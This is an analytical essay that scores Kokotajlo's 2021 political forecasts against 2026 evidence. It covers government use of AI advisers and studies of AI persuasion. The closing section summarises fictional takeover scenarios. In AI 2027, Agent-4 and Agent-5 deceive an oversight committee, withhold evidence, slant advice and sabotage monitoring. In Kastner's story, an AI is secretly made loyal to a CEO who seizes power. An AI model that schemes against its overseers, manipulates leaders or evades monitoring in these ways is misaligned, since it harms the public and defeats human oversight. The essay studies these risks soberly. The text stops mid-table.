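On 2 September 2026, the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Adviser System, which consists of 32 specialised assistants. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the assistants will analyse policies, laws and strategies, estimate their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and give ministers recommendations. The assistants will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said he wanted faster and more accurate decisions.

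This is an official request for recommendations on nearly everything a cabinet does. Kristersson could stop consulting ChatGPT without telling anyone, whereas a UAE minister who ignores the system's advice may have to explain why. A system that recommends a policy and then monitors its implementation also helps produce the evidence used to judge its advice. In Christiano's story, people come to depend more on AI in a similar way, as machines take over checking other machines.

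The government also wants AI to help write laws. In April 2025, it announced that a new office would link the country's laws, court rulings and public services so that AI could suggest amendments. It expected this to make law-making 70 percent faster. In November 2026, the secretary-general of the cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was developing a "legislative intelligence" system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The 70 percent figure is still a target, and no result has been published to compare with it.

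On 8 December, three days after the cut-off for the scores, the UAE announced a law on the use of AI in federal bodies. It bars AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires people to review AI-generated decisions and recommendations (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026). *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) describes it as an attempt to balance innovation against transparency, security and individual rights. The law rules out formal delegation but can do less about unchecked advice, because an official who approves a recommendation after reading the AI's own summary has arguably reviewed it.

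### Grants, rules and invented references

The clearest case of officials acting on AI output with little checking comes from the United States. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, were deciding which grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities to cancel. According to court records that the *New York Times* described in March 2026, they gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to start with yes or no and fit into 120 characters. ChatGPT classified a grant for a museum's new heating and air-conditioning system as related. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

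Somebody had stopped reading applications, because nobody who had read the museum's would have reached that conclusion. But DOGE staff already wanted to cut grants when they arrived, so ChatGPT didn't persuade them to do it. They used it to make the cuts quickly, and some grantees lost their funding because of its mistakes.

Other American officials have used AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that they didn't need perfect rules: "We want good enough." Staff heard that Gemini could produce a draft in 20 minutes. Drafting is at the bottom of the ladder, but writing a regulation involves many small decisions about definitions, exceptions and deadlines. If the lawyers who receive a draft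 have no time to reconsider these decisions, the department is relying on Gemini to make them.

Invented references in finished reports show the same lack of checking. In May 2025, a White House commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the report didn't exist, and the *Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's software in the web addresses of some references. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report after an academic found invented sources and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used GPT-4o.

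A false reference shows that nobody checked it, but AI may not have changed the conclusions. Kennedy had held his views on food and vaccines for years, and Deloitte said its corrections left its recommendations unchanged. If that is true, the government would have received the same advice with real references, because the recommendations didn't depend on them.

### Executives and lobbyists

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has used AI much as executives do in Christiano's story. In August 2025 he published five prompts that he used with the company's assistant, Copilot. One asked what was likely to be on a colleague's mind before their next meeting, and another asked for the probability that a product would launch on time. But Nadella was advertising his own product, and unlike Christiano's executives, he could presumably have run the meeting without it.

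AI-assisted lobbyists have also appeared. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had used an AI-powered platform called CiviClick for the campaign. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written. The vote was close enough that even a small effect could have mattered. But gas companies and business groups had also lobbied hard by traditional means, and nobody has shown that the emails changed a vote.

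### Military use

Armies have more reason than ministries to act quickly on a machine's output, because delay can be deadly. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers said that early in the war they sometimes approved a strike after only about 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

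If the officers' account is right, they followed recommendations without checking them, and the consequences were far worse than those of a cancelled grant. But the Israeli officers could have read the underlying intelligence and didn't because they were under pressure to find more targets, whereas the commanders in Christiano's story can't check their machines however hard they try. An army can fix the officers' problem by giving its analysts more time, but there may be no way to fix the one Christiano describes.

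American forces have mostly acknowledged milder uses. In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, who commanded US troops in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become very close and that he was using AI to improve his decisions. Two months later, the Pentagon gave about three million military and civilian staff access to a version of Gemini. This made AI widely available, but it doesn't show what staff ask it or whether they follow its suggestions.

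### How many officials use it

Surveys best measure AI use among frontline staff. In early 2024, the Alan Turing Institute reported the results of a survey of 938 British public service professionals in health, education, social work and the emergency services. It found that 22 percent were using generative AI and 45 percent knew of its use in their area of work. The respondents were mostly doctors, teachers and social workers rather than people who make policy.

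The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot for three months in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, largely by drafting documents and summarising meetings. The Department for Business and Trade, which took part, evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. In its survey, 22 percent of users said they had noticed fabricated information in Copilot's output.

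That last figure is hard to interpret. Users who noticed an error had evidently checked, at least that time. Those who noticed none may have received accurate answers or unknowingly accepted false ones, and a survey can't distinguish between these two groups.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments can show whether officials check an AI's recommendations, because the researchers know the right answers. If officials accept 95 percent of the sound recommendations but only 20 percent of the bad ones that researchers have planted, they are checking well. If they accept 90 percent of the bad ones, they are hardly checking, even if their work looks excellent as long as the AI is right.

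*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm to help identify supposed benefit cheats and ruined thousands of innocent families. The experiments also don't show whether participants trusted both sources too much.

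More recent models give fluent explanations with their answers, unlike tools that only output a number. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants business problems to solve, including one that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI solved that problem correctly, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4. The consultants analysed such problems for a living, so expertise doesn't reliably protect people from convincing mistakes.

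*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, came closest to testing political influence. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They discussed it with a chatbot that was either neutral or secretly instructed to favour liberal or conservative views. Participants who used a biased chatbot moved their final budgets toward its side, even when it opposed their own party.

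Unlike a real mayor, the participants had no colleagues, finance department or voters who would complain. They also had little reason to care about an imaginary city. Still, the experiment suggests that a slanted adviser could influence people's decisions about how to divide money, as well as the opinions they state. Repeating it with actual council members and a budget they know would be more informative.

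### Dependence and influence

An official can depend heavily on AI without moving toward the aims of the AI or its maker. DOGE is the clearest example, since its staff relied on ChatGPT's answers to carry out their own plan. AI influences an official only when a slant in its advice changes what the official wants or does. Researchers could test for this by giving similar officials AI advisers with different slants and comparing their decisions, as Fisher and colleagues did with ordinary citizens. No government is known to have run such a test on its own staff.

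A single piece of advice is poor evidence of whether ChatGPT favours its maker, OpenAI. ChatGPT told Kyle that small businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because of a "lack of government or institutional support" and limited funding. That answer suits OpenAI, which would benefit if governments subsidised its customers. But a civil servant or a trade association would probably have told him the same, and Kyle's government was already enthusiastic about AI. Testing for bias would require asking ChatGPT many questions on which good policy conflicts with OpenAI's interests.

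Small slants in AI advice could add up if many officials consult the same few models. In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot barely changed its users' views on a subject that seldom came up. A cabinet's AI adviser, by contrast, discusses only policy. Its users also have more reason to take it seriously than voters who use a chatbot to plan a holiday, and they might in time trust it as people trust the personal assistants in Barnes's scenarios. But ministers also hear from rival advisers every day, many of whom have strong views and long experience of winning arguments.

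In the documented cases, officials in several countries use AI for drafting and looking things up. At least two governments have leaders who ask AI for advice or have set up an AI system to provide it. A few officials have acted on AI output after very little checking. No documented case shows an AI system steering an official toward its own goals or its maker's.

### Scores for Christiano's statements

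The scores below measure direction only. A statement scores 2 if it is already true, 1 if practice has clearly moved that way and 0 if it hasn't. These scores don't count toward the total for the twenty claims.

The last row records an omission, which doesn't affect Kokotajlo's score, although readers who had only his story would not have expected AI advisers.

| No. | Statement | Score | Reason |
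|---|---|---|---|
| M | Chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants | 1 | Nadella prepares for meetings with AI, but nothing suggests that he couldn't manage without it |
| N | Regulators adopt policies pushed by AI-assisted lobbyists | 1 | A Californian regulator rejected rules after an AI-assisted campaign, whose effect on the vote is unknown |
| O | Defence staff cannot understand the forces they have bought | Unscoreable | Armies keep such problems secret, and the Israeli officers reportedly skipped checks that they could have made |
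| None | Officials take advice from AI | Omitted | *What 2026 looks like* contains no claim about it |

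## Adding up the score

The twenty political claims from *What 2026 looks like* happen to divide into five hits, five partial hits, five misses and five that public evidence can't settle. The last column multiplies each claim's score by its difficulty, for use in a weighted total.

| No. | Claim | Type | Difficulty | Score | Score × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States write propaganda with language models | Deployment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
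| 2 | The models let them cheaply produce far more | Deployment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | AI astroturfing boosts much political content | Deployment | 4 | Unscoreable | – |
| 4 | Campaigns write and test content with AI | Deployment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Some campaigns train models on changes of opinion | Deployment | 4 | Unscoreable | – |
| 6 | Campaigns do this a lot | Deployment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | AI propaganda gets more powerful | Capability | 3 | 2 | 6 |
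| 8 | Rules on AI propaganda are a patchwork | Effect | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | Conformism, censorship and polarisation get worse | Effect | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Most people adopt their platform's opinions | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots for changing users' views | Deployment | 4 | Unscoreable | – |
| 12 | Chatbots discuss politics consistently and at length | Capability | 3 | 1 | 3 |
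| 13 | Companies adjust chatbots that cause offence | Deployment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 14 | Rival territories' chatbots differ on politics | Deployment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | Some executives restrain chatbots on tax and regulation | Deployment | 4 | Unscoreable | – |
| 16 | Neural networks scan posts for more and more offences | Deployment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | Newsfeeds steer users away from censorable posts | Deployment | 4 | Unscoreable | – |
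| 18 | A religious or conservative group builds its own services | Deployment | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 19 | Most people keep to one internet territory | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | The online environment causes gridlock | Effect | 3 | 0 | 0 |

### The total under different rules

The plain mean of the fifteen scored claims is

(5 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 15/15 = 1.00,

which is half of the maximum. This gives the same weight to a prediction that platforms would go on scanning posts as to one that most people would settle in a single part of the internet. Weighting the scores by difficulty gives

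Σ (difficulty × score) / Σ difficulty = 36/44 = 0.82.

Other rules give other totals:

| Rule | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out unscoreable claims | 15/15 = 1.00 | 36/44 = 0.82 |
| Count them as misses | 15/20 = 0.75 | 36/64 = 0.56 |
| Count them as hits | 25/20 = 1.25 | 76/64 = 1.19 |
| Leave them out, and give late arrivals full marks | 16/15 = 1.07 | 39/44 = 0.89 |
| Leave them out, and give late arrivals nothing | 15/15 = 1.00 | 36/44 = 0.82 |
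| Leave them out, and give credit only if AI was the cause | 14/15 = 0.93 | 32/44 = 0.73 |

The total hardly depends on how the scoring treats developments that came late. A more lenient rule could raise the score only for claim 4, because campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024. Even that would be generous, since no campaign is known to have confirmed testing content with AI. A stricter rule would change nothing, because none of the fifteen points came from a late development.

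The five unscoreable claims matter much more. All have a difficulty of 4, and four are about 2024. They are unlikely to be all true or all false, so the second and third rows are best read as limits.

The strictest combination of rules gives 32/64, or 0.50, and the most lenient gives 26/20, or 1.30. Both are below the 1.34 calculated from Spicer's counts for the first three chapters in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He graded more quickly and by different tests, so the 0.04 gap between his figure and the most lenient one isn't meaningful. But the gap is 0.34 when the plain mean is used, which fits his impression that the story did worse on society than on technology.

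The type of claim makes a larger difference than any of these rules:

| Type | Claims | Scored | Points | Mean | Mean if unscoreable claims are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Deployment | 13 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Effect | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Effect claims rank last under every rule. Their only two points come from claim 8, on regulation. The other four effect claims, about people's opinions, online habits and governments, all score 0. The order of capability and deployment claims is less certain, because there are only two capability claims and deployment would overtake capability if all the unscoreable claims were true.

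Kokotajlo also did best on the easiest predictions. All four claims with a difficulty of 1 or 2 are hits, and they account for 8 of the 15 points. The seven claims with a difficulty of 3 average 0.86 points. The four scored claims with a difficulty of 4 average 0.25, though that average would rise to 1.22 if all five unscoreable claims turned out to be true.

### Fewer tests than claims

Many of the claims depend on the same assumption and so tend to succeed or fail together. If people don't sort themselves into internet territories, for instance, they can't adopt the opinions of those territories either. The claims fall roughly into five groups:

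| Shared assumption | Claims | Points / scored claims | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes persuasive content cheaper and better | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 6/4 | 1.50 |
| Organisations train AI to change what people think or write | 5, 6, 11, 17 | 0/1 | 0.00 |
| Companies shape what chatbots say about politics | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| The internet sorts people by ideology | 9, 10, 18, 19, 20 | 1/5 | 0.20 |
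| Platforms and governments police content | 8, 16 | 4/2 | 2.00 |

Averaging the five group means gives 1.01, almost the same as the plain mean, so the large group about sorting did not drag down the total unfairly. But the overlap does make the total less certain. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

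where n is the number of answers, m is the average size of a group and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Here n is 15 and m is 3. If ρ is 0.5, which is a guess, the fifteen scores are worth about 7.5 independent ones. The usual margin of error would then be about 0.6 in either direction, so a difference of 0.2 between two forecasters' totals could easily be luck.

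### What others concluded

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that the rise in AI propaganda "failed to materialize". That goes too far, since the two claims about state propaganda score three out of a possible four points. His statement is much more accurate about the effects of propaganda than about its production.

Kokotajlo began to have doubts in late 2022, but he wondered whether he was just in a more optimistic mood and thought it was too early to tell. He later told Collier that he had "basically missed", though with "huge error bars" on how much bots affect political discussion. That assessment is fair for the claims that made his political story unusual, but a little harsh for the easier ones.

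The reader who told him he had been right pointed to flattering chatbots, systems that remove posts before publication, recommendation algorithms that narrow people's choices in advance, and platforms that let AI agents run accounts without telling the audience.

These things could matter a great deal, but counting them as hits would change the prediction, which was that AI would move people toward particular political views. Recommendation algorithms can do that, but claim 10 already covers them.

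### Why the misses happened

Of the several explanations that Kokotajlo and Collier considered, the change in technology companies' politics best explains why the internet didn't split into territories. Another, the difficulty of holding people's attention and changing their opinions for long, best explains why so few people adopted the views that AI promoted to them.

#### Slow adoption

Kokotajlo usually says that governments, companies and campaigns were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, though he told Collier that this might not be true. If they were slower, AI use should have been low in 2024 and higher afterwards.

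Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, found something like this among 12,977 candidates for American federal, state and local office. They ran AI detectors on the candidates' websites, emails and X posts from 2023 to 2025, which flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images. In races for state legislatures and the US House of Representatives, detected AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 but not between 2023 and 2024. Incumbents used about 20 percent less of it than challengers, which also fits the idea that people in power were slow to adopt AI. But better-funded campaigns used slightly more, so being established doesn't fully explain the slowness.

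The true figures are probably higher. Among 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, the detectors flagged nothing for 48 percent. But many of those tools help with phone calls, text messages or note-taking, and wouldn't leave AI-written text on a website.

Slow adoption explains the 2024 campaigns well, and so claims 4 and 6. It doesn't explain foreign propaganda, which began when predicted, or why people's opinions changed so little once AI use had grown.

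#### Companies that changed sides

Kokotajlo told Collier that it became uncool for technology companies to favour the left, and that some then supported Donald Trump while others became more explicitly neutral. If this shift explains the misses, moderation should have loosened, giving conservatives less reason to leave the big platforms, while campaigns and foreign states carried on as before. All of these things happened. Meta's retreat from moderation in 2025 and Musk's purchase of Twitter are direct evidence of the shift, and claims 9 and 19 depended on the old trend continuing.

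But a company that changes sides may have just as much influence in the other direction, so the companies' politics can't explain why claim 10 failed.

#### Models that are hard to tilt

Collier suggested that developers have found it hard to make an AI that isn't what she called a "normie lib". If so, companies that try should get crude or weak results. Grok and Gab's Arya both fit this prediction, since each kept giving left-leaning answers that its owner presumably didn't want.

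It is easy, however, to tilt a model on a single subject. Velez and colleagues did it with a few hidden instructions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test built from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, found that some models filter out claims critical of China even when the claims have a factual basis. Changing a model's whole outlook without anyone noticing seems to be much harder. Claim 14 lost a point because rival chatbots disagree less than Kokotajlo expected, and this difficulty helps explain why they do. It doesn't apply to newsfeeds or campaign ads.

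#### Beliefs that are hard to move

Collier also doubted that people are very persuadable on core political beliefs. If so, even a good argument should have only small effects on people who pay close attention to it. The results of the best test so far are more complicated.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted about British policy issues with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48 percent supported it afterward.

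The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Donations followed a similar pattern. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

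Opinions on policy therefore seem easy to change, but making the change last seems hard. Party loyalty may be harder to change, but the experiment didn't test it.

Attention is the other limit. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were being paid. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore depended on people being willing to read long messages. If a campaign persuaded 5 percent of voters to have one such conversation, average opinion would move by

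0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points

straight away, and only about 0.1 points would remain after ten months. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, how much people see of a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. AI has made it cheap to produce arguments but not to find people who will listen to them.

#### An effect that nobody has seen

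The remaining possibility is that the propaganda worked and nobody noticed. Much AI use does go unseen. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one disclosure of AI use across all the campaign websites they searched, and none in 505 X posts whose images their detector had flagged. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that deceptive deepfakes were rarer in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected. But people there used generative AI in other ways that journalists and fact-checkers hadn't expected, including openly artificial or promotional content and efforts to make one narrative dominate.

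A large effect would be much harder to hide than the use of AI. Pollsters can measure a change in opinion without knowing what caused it, so if most people had adopted the views of their platform, surveys would show it. But surveys could easily miss a change of one point, or a change in something pollsters seldom ask about. Kokotajlo told Collier that he often looks at Reddit to learn what people think about a subject, even though he knows that bots could easily mislead him. If many people do the same, fake accounts could change what people believe about their neighbours' opinions while barely changing people's own opinions.

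### What following trends would have scored

A total of 1.00 means little without a comparison. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had simply extended existing trends, accepting every claim with a difficulty of 3 or less and rejecting the rest. Rejecting a claim earns 2 minus the claim's own score, so rejecting a false claim, which scores 0, earns 2.

On the eleven claims the forecaster accepts, the score is the same as Kokotajlo's, 14 points. On the four scored claims with a difficulty of 4, the forecaster earns 7 points and Kokotajlo earns 1. The trend-follower's mean is therefore

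(14 + 7) / 15 = 1.40,

compared with 1.00 for Kokotajlo.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to him. Rejecting a detailed claim is usually safe and takes no imagination. The grader also rated difficulty in 2026, already knowing which claims had failed, and may have remembered those claims as less likely than they seemed at the time. If claims 10 and 19 were in fact in line with a trend, the trend-follower would have accepted both, and the mean would fall to 17/15, or 1.13. If claim 6 was too, the two forecasters would tie.

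The unscoreable claims could also reverse the result, since Kokotajlo accepted all five and the trend-follower rejects them all. If k of them are true, Kokotajlo gets 15 + 2k points and the trend-follower gets 21 + 2(5 − k). The totals are equal when k is 4, so Kokotajlo wins only if all five are true.

The trend-follower would also have expected more censorship, polarisation and gridlock, and would have been wrong about claims 9 and 20, as Kokotajlo was. But the trend-follower would have predicted only a worse online environment, not one that most people live inside and believe.

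### Kokotajlo's challenge

A list of yeses and noes doesn't meet Kokotajlo's challenge to his critics, which calls for an equally detailed but more accurate story from 2021. The closest candidate is the central five-year scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which Barnes published four months after his story. Three of its statements, about controversial topics, election information and romantic chatbots, already have scores of 1, 0 and 0. Four more are specific enough to consider:

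| Statement from Barnes's central scenario | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People try to identify biased assistants but disagree about how | 2 | Newspapers, companies and researchers ran tests that counted different things as bias |
| Assistants are useful but obviously limited | 1 | They are useful, but more capable than this suggests |
| Assistants learn to argue for what the user already believes, and to caricature the other side | 1 | Many change their answers to suit the user, but they often present both sides fairly |
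| People find it hard to leave their assistant | Unscoreable | Nobody seems to have measured this for ordinary users |

Including the three earlier scores, Barnes's mean is 5/6, or 0.83, slightly below Kokotajlo's 1.00. The two are effectively tied, because with only six scored statements, a single point changes the mean by 0.17. Barnes doesn't meet the challenge in any case, because she described the world five and ten years ahead without saying how it would get from one point to the other.

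She did avoid his worst errors. Her central scenario for 2026 has no divided internet or paralysed governments, and greater polarisation and segregation appear only in the ten-year version. She had looked at how often people change their politics, and cited a figure of about 5 percent of Americans switching their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also warned that worries about persuasion and declining public reasoning were "likely to get overblown" because they were tied up with the culture wars of the time, and so needed somewhat stronger evidence.

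The detail in Kokotajlo's story only partly excuses its lower accuracy on effects. A longer story is less likely to come true as a whole, but its mean score falls only if the added claims are less likely than the rest, as his claims about effects were. His milder forecast in *Persuasion Tools*, made nine months earlier, is too general to score claim by claim, but it describes the politics of 2026 better than the story does.

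## What the record implies for scenarios of captured leaders

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has no AI advisers, but several later scenarios depend on AI advisers achieving elite capture, meaning control or lasting influence over leaders, executives or officials. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025. Its executives start deferring to an AI's strategic advice in June 2027, so it is too early to score those passages. The 2021 record is only indirect evidence about them.

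### An adviser with its own aims

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research. In one of the story's two endings, the United States keeps racing against China and AI captures the government.

Inside the company, a model called Agent-3 advises on dividing resources and handling relations with the government. Executives are sceptical at first but defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. It is less useful when results are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

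The next model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with the company's. Researchers find signs of this, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 and gather power for it.

Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by controlling what the members see. It withholds evidence that would make them stop and quickly supplies impressive-looking evidence in its favour. The members need little persuasion because China is only a few months behind and they have already decided that things are probably fine.

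In the AI 2027 scenario, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027. It talks to them by video through a charismatic avatar, and almost all of them use it for hours every day. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser. It slants its advice and brokers favours, for example by mentioning that a senator might cooperate if she got something in return. By mid-2028 the authorities accept nearly all its recommendations. It convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing.

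Agent-5 serves its own aims throughout *AI 2027* without hypnotising anyone. Officials keep consulting it mainly because its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. According to a note in the scenario, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

### An adviser with a secret master

Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, kept the company and the timeline but had the AI serve a human. OpenBrain's chief executive fears the government will push him aside. He talks about this with a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and the more they discuss a secret plan, the more he believes in it. He pretends to be investigating spies so that a few submissive employees will give him the access he needs. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's models to be loyal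 to him while appearing to follow the official rules.

Much of the remaining influence comes from advice. When members of the Oversight Committee consider seizing more power, Agent-4 scares them off by exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 and the committee lobby the government to merge all American AI projects into one. By late 2028 Agent-5 is writing speeches and planning careers for nearly every ambitious person, but it helps the chief executive and his allies more and quietly sabotages his rivals at crucial moments. One of those allies becomes president and makes the chief executive a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself, leaving the president in office but without power.

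The members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself. Kastner's plot requires that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner acknowledged some tension between these conditions, because a chief executive who can't check the AI's goals can't be sure that it is loyal to him. An AI that serves him would look the same from the outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later.

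A commenter under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage would be enough. Unless the AI were vastly better than humans at politics, the commenter guessed, these methods would multiply the odds of success by 10 at most:

new odds = 10 × old odds.

The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds of taking over depends on the starting point. In an invented example, it would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance to about 53 percent. Kastner replied that the chief executive starts with power and prestige and might rise a long way through luck and skill alone.

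The commenter also argued that TikTok could never have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power, because the losing side would have noticed. TikTok is a poor comparison in one respect, since it chose videos and didn't brief the candidates on both sides. But defeated politicians have a strong motive to look for foul play, and Kastner's plot depends on the government dismissing the rival chief executives who suspect something is wrong.

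### An adviser that backs many people

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* again describes an AI seeking power for itself, this time by helping ambitious humans. A friend of the author thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people adapt to new tricks and push back against anyone who gains too much. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries anyway, so an AI could help someone else do it. The AI could back many people and concentrate on those who make progress. The heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they helped to build. Their companies could also give the AI access to customers' code and conversations.

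The essay concedes that most people with a dictator's ambitions fail. A portfolio makes up for this only if the failures stay quiet. As an illustration, suppose an AI backs 20 people and each has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

But if each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is the same 64 percent, and a single scandal could put everyone on guard against the rest.

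The essay cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that AI can already manipulate people. In these cases, some users become deluded during long involvement with a chatbot and damage their own lives. This shows that some people are very susceptible, but it is little evidence of how many company or government leaders are.

### Five links

For any of these advisers to capture a government, five things have to happen. The 2021 predictions provide evidence about some of them:

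| Link | What has to happen | Evidence from the 2021 story |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI gives advice that is useful and persuasive enough | Claims 7 and 12, on persuasion and political conversation, score 2 and 1 |
| Consultation | Leaders ask for its advice and keep asking | None |
| Influence | The advice changes their decisions | Claim 10, on people adopting their platform's opinions, scores 0, but it is about the public |
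| Direction | The changes favour the AI or the person it serves | Claim 14, on rival chatbots, scores 1, and claims 11 and 15, on deliberate tilting, are unscoreable |
| No correction | Staff, rivals and other AI systems fail to notice or to stop it | None |

A Swedish prime minister asked chatbots for second opinions, and the UAE has approved an AI adviser for its cabinet. Leaders started consulting AI earlier than they do in *AI 2027*, though the systems were much weaker.

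An AI that tells every politician what that politician wants to hear may change many decisions, but it pushes rivals in opposite directions, so nobody gains control. The flattery that makes today's chatbots unreliable advisers therefore also makes them poor tools for capture. To capture leaders, an AI would have to flatter them on most questions and still steer them on the few that matter to it or to whoever controls it.

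The 2021 story correctly predicted that companies would fix chatbots whose political answers caused offence. But those answers were public, and people shared screenshots of them. When an adviser gives a minister slanted advice in private, nobody is offended and there may be nothing to share.

Another AI might notice instead. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written in collaboration with the AI Futures Project, describes two AI advisers with opposite loyalties. Agent-4 writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, says that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and hints to some that it could help them personally. More than a dozen governments begin to use it, cautiously at first. The White House, however, gets its advice from Elara-3, which a rival company has aligned. When the government has the two models test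 each other, Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. Agent-4 casts so much doubt on Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

So a second AI can help, but somebody still has to decide which of the two to believe, and the second AI has to be independent of the first. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 helps to monitor Agent-5 but is secretly on its side.

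### What one hit in five is worth

It is tempting to take the record on effect claims as the chance that AI advice would have the predicted effect on leaders. One of the five effect claims was a hit, and the other four were misses. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how often such claims come true and treats every hit rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k hits in n claims, the estimated rate is

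(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

Even if the five claims were independent, the 95 percent range would run from about 4 to 64 percent. They aren't independent, because all four misses assume that the internet sorts people by ideology. The hit is also a doubtful guide, since it is about whether governments pass rules and not about whether AI changes anyone's mind. The estimate depends heavily on how the reader handles these problems:

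| Way of counting | Hits | Claims | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
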